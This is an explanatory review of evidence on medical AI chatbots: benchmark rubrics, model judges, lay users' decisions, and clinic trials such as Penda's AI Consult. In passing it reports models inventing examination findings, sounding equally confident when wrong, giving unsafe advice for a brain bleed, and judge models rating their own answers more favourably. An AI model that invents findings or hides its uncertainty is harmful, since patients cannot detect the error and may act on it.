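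Knowing what a guideline contains evidently differs from using it for a patient, but the low scores exaggerate the gap. The criteria for matching evidence to the case required an answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the instructions had asked only for an interpretation. An answer could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. NOHARM is strict about unstated steps in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test any doctors, so nobody knows whether 45% is a good score.

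Length affects scores here too. When the researchers asked two of the models for more detailed answers, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 extra characters. Adjusting for length didn't change the ranking on laboratory reports. But length does put doctors at a disadvantage on tests like this one. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

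Guidelines don't specify how to combine the criteria into a score. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that automatically generates its rubrics from guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for letting people weight each criterion without a clear rationale. *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out that HealthBench also lets strengths make up for faults. On a 20-point rubric, an answer that earns 16 points but loses 10 for one dangerous instruction still scores 0.30 under HealthBench's rule. Zhao and colleagues give an answer zero if it contains any of the safety-critical errors on their list. This harsher rule is closer to how a patient would experience the mistake.

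### A developer's own test

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers conversations that health professionals start, such as requests for advice on a case or help with documentation. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) count 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria in the benchmark.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers, with unlimited time and internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, their answers scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. Rival companies' models also matched or beat the physicians, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8.

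About a third of the conversations came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included extra examples of the hardest ones. This should have made the test harder for the models, so it doesn't explain their lead. But OpenAI designed the test, and it also turns physicians' feedback into rubrics to improve its models. The models have therefore probably had a good deal of indirect practice at meeting this kind of criterion, while the physicians who wrote the answers may have had none. The set-up also makes a large difference, since moving GPT-5.4 into the clinicians' version added 10.9 points, more than twice its original lead over the physicians.

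In a separate comparison by OpenAI, a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to doctors' replies. The panel also found that the model failed less often than the doctors to ask for context it needed or to adapt its advice to local healthcare. OpenAI reports that its automatic monitors flagged factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier. Unlike benchmark scores, this figure comes from real use, but it is relative and relies on the developer's own monitors. The panel's ratings are better evidence about physicians' replies. They are consistent with the benchmark scores and don't depend on a fixed list of criteria.

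### Can a model do the marking?

NOHARM, HealthBench and the guideline benchmark all use models to judge answers. Wu and colleagues compared their judge with three physicians on 1,410 decisions about whether an answer included an action. On a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as smaller disagreements, the judge's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.78. Replacing the model that does the final review changed the result very little.

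Zhao and colleagues also found that their judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The judge's kappa with the majority of three physicians was 0.86, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a reference their colleagues supplied. Both the judge and the physicians did worst at assessing whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The check covered only one model's answers, all to laboratory cases.

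*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* is a broader test, in which ten physicians and nine model judges assessed answers to 3,800 examination-style questions, with between two and ten physicians on each. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.71 that individual physicians reached with their colleagues. But four of the five models that assessed their own answers rated them more favourably than models from other families did. Physicians also abstained from judging more often as questions got harder, while seven of the nine model judges abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer.

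A judge model could be biased towards models from its own maker. Wu and colleagues tested for this and found that Claude and Gemini judges also gave OpenAI's models the highest marks, so the models' top ranking did not depend on using an OpenAI judge.

High agreement with physicians still doesn't prove that a judge is right. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the judge for the original HealthBench, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 of the cases behind this claim, in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66.2% of them.

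Nobody had independently established the correct answers, so "clinician-level agreement" is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If GPT-4.1 was wrong whenever it and the two clinicians did not all agree, it was right 66% of the time and the clinicians about 88%. If it was right in all those cases, it was right 100% of the time and the clinicians about 79%. Neither extreme is likely, and both assume that all three were right whenever they agreed.

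Judges are less dependable when they have to decide for themselves how harmful an answer is. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) used five language models instead of physicians to score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the group's average, while another's scores for factual and informational harm were 0.4 times the average. They used the median score to limit the influence of any one model, but the median doesn't show which model was right.

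The evidence therefore supports having physicians decide how much each action matters and having a model check whether the answer includes it. But this evidence comes from ordinary answers, not from answers by models trained to score well on such checks.

### Are these standards just more opinions?

Doctors' ratings of advice may be open to the same doubts as doctors' replies. Kaul and Khurshid argue that agreement with guidelines or clinicians' opinions doesn't show that patients get better. They examined 789 published evaluations of language models that nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of them relied on guidelines or human opinion for the right answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that drew on what had happened to real patients.

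Kaul and Khurshid also traced about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors who write criteria defer to documents and leave out much of their own experience. The gap may also arise because doctors know a better standard than they manage to meet in a busy clinic. If so, their criteria are a better target for a chatbot than their behaviour. Both explanations are probably true in some cases, since doctors depart from guidelines sometimes by oversight and sometimes for good reasons.

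Kaul and Khurshid describe a case that shows what guidelines can miss. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the ankles swell. She was also taking furosemide for the swelling, and a potassium supplement because the furosemide lowered her potassium. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, recommended more furosemide in an answer it described as guideline-directed. Her physician had recognized that each drug was creating the need for the next, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. This is a single published success that Kaul and Khurshid chose to make their point. It is stronger evidence against applying guidelines mechanically than against expert ratings, because a specialist who noticed the chain could have rated "stop diltiazem" a 9.

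The objection is right that these standards rest on doctors' judgment, but they have advantages over a recorded reply. Several doctors rate each action separately, which shows where they disagree. They also consider harmful actions and omissions that the original reply didn't mention. Each rating applies to a single action, and in the guideline benchmark to a stated reason, so a critic can challenge one item without rejecting the whole standard. A reference reply is much harder to challenge because it doesn't record why the doctor left something out.

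Using several raters helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three physicians wrongly gives a kind of action a 9 one time in ten. If these mistakes are independent, all three will make them at once about one time in 1,000. If the mistake comes from something they all learned in medical school, all three will make it one time in ten, and the standard will then contain a unanimous severe rating that is wrong. Kaul and Khurshid mention the blood test for prostate cancer, which randomized trials showed to be less worthwhile for screening than doctors had expected. A panel that rated the test before those trials might well have agreed closely and been wrong.

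Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of AI second opinions, that consensus is no substitute for quality. NOHARM's raters at least worked separately, so they couldn't persuade one another. But most of the specialists came from academic medical centres, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They may consider a referral or a scan essential when a rural doctor would reasonably wait. A chatbot that met their standard perfectly could still give advice that many patients can't follow.

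Some standards are also based partly on the replies they are meant to improve on. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, rejects matching against a reference answer, but a language model drafts each of its rubrics from the original doctor's reply. Physicians then add missing criteria and correct the weights until they have no further changes to make. How much the rubric improves on the reply depends on how carefully the physicians check the draft, and they have little reason to keep checking one that seems complete.

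Kaul and Khurshid would rather test models on how well they predict the results of randomized trials, and train them on records that connect treatments to outcomes. That would improve answers to questions such as which of two drugs prevents more strokes, but it would help less with much of what patients ask a chatbot. For example, no ethics committee would approve a trial that kept half of a group of feverish newborns at home. Records can show how many such babies have a serious infection, but someone still has to decide how small that risk must be before a parent can safely wait until morning.

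## From a good reply to good care

A parent who gets perfect advice about a feverish newborn can still misread or doubt it, or may have described the problem badly. Premise 4, that a good reply leads to good care, assumes that this seldom matters. Rating replies can't test the premise, however careful the raters are, because no patient takes part. To test it, researchers have to give people the advice and see what they do with it.

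### Good chatbots, poor decisions

The most direct test is a randomized study from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in late 2024 and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind.

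Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

On average, models given the full scenarios named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

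The chat transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, after the chat | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that the models often received too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

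The second drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Even if every correct answer came from the chat, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant suggestion kept it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

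The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant would have been unsafe even if they had followed the advice exactly.

A doctor interviewing a patient can make up for a poor opening message by asking about what it left out. Many of the replies that developers train on come from single exchanges, with no interview. A reply can also be sensible given what the patient wrote and still be wrong for the patient, and someone who rates it without seeing the full scenario can't tell that it's wrong.

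### Would newer models close the gap?

All three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether people would make better decisions with them. Their results give reason for doubt. They tested the models on examination questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

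Simulated patients were a poor substitute for the human participants. A language model playing the patient chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did, and its scores were only weakly related to theirs across scenarios. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

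*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in whole conversations with simulated patients, in which the models also acted for the patients, for example by booking appointments. Triage, the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care, was acceptable in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest. A common fault was carrying out an administrative request without asking about symptoms.

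Newer models are clearly better at this task. But the simulated patients may have been easier to help than real ones, so people using the best model would probably fall short of 88%.

The Oxford participants weren't ill either. They worked from a written description, received £2.25, and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. A frightened patient might try harder or think less clearly. The result is good evidence that a model's score alone doesn't predict what its users will decide, but the gap could be much larger or smaller for people with real symptoms.

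### Readers can't tell which answers are wrong

Some of the Oxford participants rejected good suggestions. People can also accept bad ones, as Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online healthcare platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

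Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that could harm them or lead them to seek medical care they didn't need.

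The study measured what people said they would do, and some would presumably have checked with someone before acting. The doctors' answers came from an online platform, where the quality of replies varies, so matching their ratings may not have been hard. Even so, physicians had already identified the inaccurate answers as poor, and readers without medical training didn't rate them lower.

A small experiment with more recent models supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models. They rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest for potential harm. Ten lay readers rated all three models about equally well.

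The two groups answered different questions. The lay readers rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its scores for completeness. The study had ten lay readers, aged about 25 on average, so it can't establish how patients in general judge advice.

Lay readers tended to find the ChatGPT answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. This is worth testing in a larger study. If it holds more widely, improving an answer by doctors' standards could make it less useful to the patient, and developers couldn't rely on either group's ratings alone.

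### How a doctor's manner hides an error

Patients usually can't judge whether the dose in a reply is right, and they are even less likely to notice a missing warning. They therefore judge the advice by how clear, kind and confident the reply sounds. This works fairly well with doctors, because people who write fluently about a disease have usually studied it, and because many doctors sound less confident when they are unsure.

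A chatbot can be as accurate as a doctor and still make errors that are harder for patients to catch. Suppose each answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. The doctor sounds hesitant in six of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones, so a patient who gets a second opinion whenever the doctor hesitates will check 15 answers and catch six errors. The chatbot sounds equally sure in every answer, so a patient who checks 15 of its answers at random will catch 1.5 errors on average.

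Training on doctors' replies can make this worse, because a model learns to write as if it had the test results even when it doesn't. A reply that sounds like a doctor's is then no longer evidence that the model had the information a doctor would have.

Google researchers saw this difference in live consultations. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested AI co-clinician, a system that talks to patients over video calls. It stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions, whereas the doctors' fluency varied with how confident they were about the patient's condition.

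### Whole consultations by video

AI co-clinician combines two models. One talks to the patient, while the other tracks the possible diagnoses and selects the first model's next question or examination. Shah and colleagues compared it with three primary care doctors, with a version that lacked the second model, and with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Ten junior hospital doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios, across 120 consultations, 30 in each arm. They scored each consultation as soon as it ended.

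The primary care doctors matched or outperformed AI co-clinician in every domain of the general measures of a good consultation. The gap was fairly small for the list of possible diagnoses (84% for the doctors against 73%) and the management plan (90% against 82%). It was largest for empathy, checking what the patient knew and understood, and taking a thorough history, including past illnesses and symptoms elsewhere in the body.

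The researchers also wrote separate criteria for each scenario, such as the questions a doctor must ask someone with that kind of back pain. These criteria showed larger differences in safety.

| Scores on scenario-specific criteria | Doctors | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 92% | 92% |
| Communication and counselling | 92% | 75% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% |
| Detecting red flags | 87% | 67% |
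| Physical examination | 73% | 51% |

The equal score for triage matters because choosing the right level of urgency may protect a patient even when the diagnosis is uncertain. But some omissions were serious. The system didn't properly ask about self-harm in a consultation about depression. In a case of unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, it insisted that the patient go to the emergency department but wouldn't specify any tests.

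The model also reported examination findings that nobody had observed. In a case of pancreatitis, it inferred a sign of abdominal inflammation without asking the questions needed to confirm it. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and attribute it to training models to predict the next word. A patient is unlikely to spot such an error because the invented finding fits the rest of the case.

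Several features of the test favoured the doctors. The actors were doctors themselves and knew when they were talking to a human. Shah and colleagues had chosen scenarios in which sight and sound mattered, and the doctors knew the researchers were assessing them. But the actors' medical training should have helped the AI, because it let them follow instructions and describe symptoms precisely, which the Oxford participants often couldn't do.

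Ratings of manner were also much less reliable than ratings of content. In half of the scenarios, two actors each played the patient, and the researchers compared the two actors' rankings of the doctors, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. Agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.92 for the total score on the scenario-specific criteria, but 0.14 for explaining things clearly and −0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns. A developer who relies on how a consultation felt to the patient may therefore learn little about the consultation itself.

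### A chatbot in a working clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested Google's text-based system AMIE with real patients. At a Boston primary care practice, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

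No physician stopped a chat, but a supervisor addressed the patient three times, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Without a supervisor, the patient might not have received the safety-netting advice about when to seek emergency care.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but a sample this small could easily miss a rare danger. The study also excluded many of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency. The researchers also left out pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The patients who took part needed a computer, knew that someone was watching, and were due to see a doctor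 within days.

Eight weeks later, physicians reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis among up to seven possibilities in 90% of 98 cases, and had ranked it first in 56%. In just over half of the cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's chat before the visit, which could have brought their diagnoses closer to AMIE's.

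Physicians who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's management plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. No patient received AMIE's plans, so the study can't show what would have happened if anyone had followed them. Physicians also rated the chats higher than patients did on all four measures that both groups scored, including empathy. Fewer than half of the patients felt that the system seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Patients with such doubts may well leave out important facts.

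### Fewer errors in Nairobi

The best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one means the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

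An earlier version showed that good advice isn't enough, even when the reader is a clinician. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also found many cases in which they ignored correct, useful advice. If a warning arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, it was awkward to take the plan back. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically as soon as the clinician finished each part of the notes.

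*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the effect grew after Penda began encouraging them to use it.

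In absolute terms, clinicians with the tool avoided a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. These figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where clinicians lacked the tool. Yet when Penda called patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those whose clinicians lacked the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it. The difference was not statistically significant.

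Most patients with a treatment error therefore recovered anyway, or at least felt better. Some of the errors may have been gaps in the notes, because the reviewers judged visits from their documentation and the tool prompts clinicians to document more. Other errors do harm that a follow-up call wouldn't detect. In one published example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The patient would probably have felt no different after taking it, but needless antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria.

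The measured improvement depended on who rated the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A developer with only the model's ratings would have thought the tool considerably more effective. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, though the physicians who rated the visits were independent.

### The trial that followed

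A randomized trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. It ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and ReachMD reports that both groups used the same electronic records. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool group did slightly worse in the raw figures and better in the adjusted ones, which is another reason not to read much into either. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

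As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool produced better documentation and treatment plans. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change outcomes too little to measure.

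This explanation is convincing up to a point. If the tool cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as this trial had, and the calculation ignores that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. But the explanation applies just as well to a tool that does nothing for patients, so the trial neither shows a modest benefit nor rules one out.

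Individual cases can make the benefit look more certain. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the problem on any other day. The tool may have mattered enormously for that child, but one such case would hardly change a 14-day average, and it doesn't show how often the tool distracts a clinician from something else.

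### Outcomes still to measure

At Penda, the advice went to a clinician, who could examine the patient and ignore a bad suggestion. Patients using a chatbot at home have no such protection, so the trial's reassuring safety record doesn't apply to them. The studies described here of people who receive advice directly measured choices in imaginary cases, stated intentions and satisfaction. AMIE's researchers also checked diagnoses and confirmed that the two patients who missed their appointments came to no harm.

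None of these studies randomly assigned people with real symptoms to get advice from a chatbot or go without it, and then compared their health. They therefore can't show whether such advice gets seriously ill people to hospital sooner, or how many healthy people it sends there. They also don't show what happens over months or years, which matters most for patients with chronic disease. And they didn't compare patients advised by a chatbot trained to copy doctors with patients advised by one trained on explicit criteria.

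Such a trial wouldn't have to deny anyone care. As in Oxford, the control group could use whatever it normally uses at home, and everyone could still see a doctor. Researchers could count delayed diagnoses, unnecessary emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. Serious harm is rare enough that they would probably need tens of thousands of participants, a tiny fraction of the people who already ask chatbots about their health.
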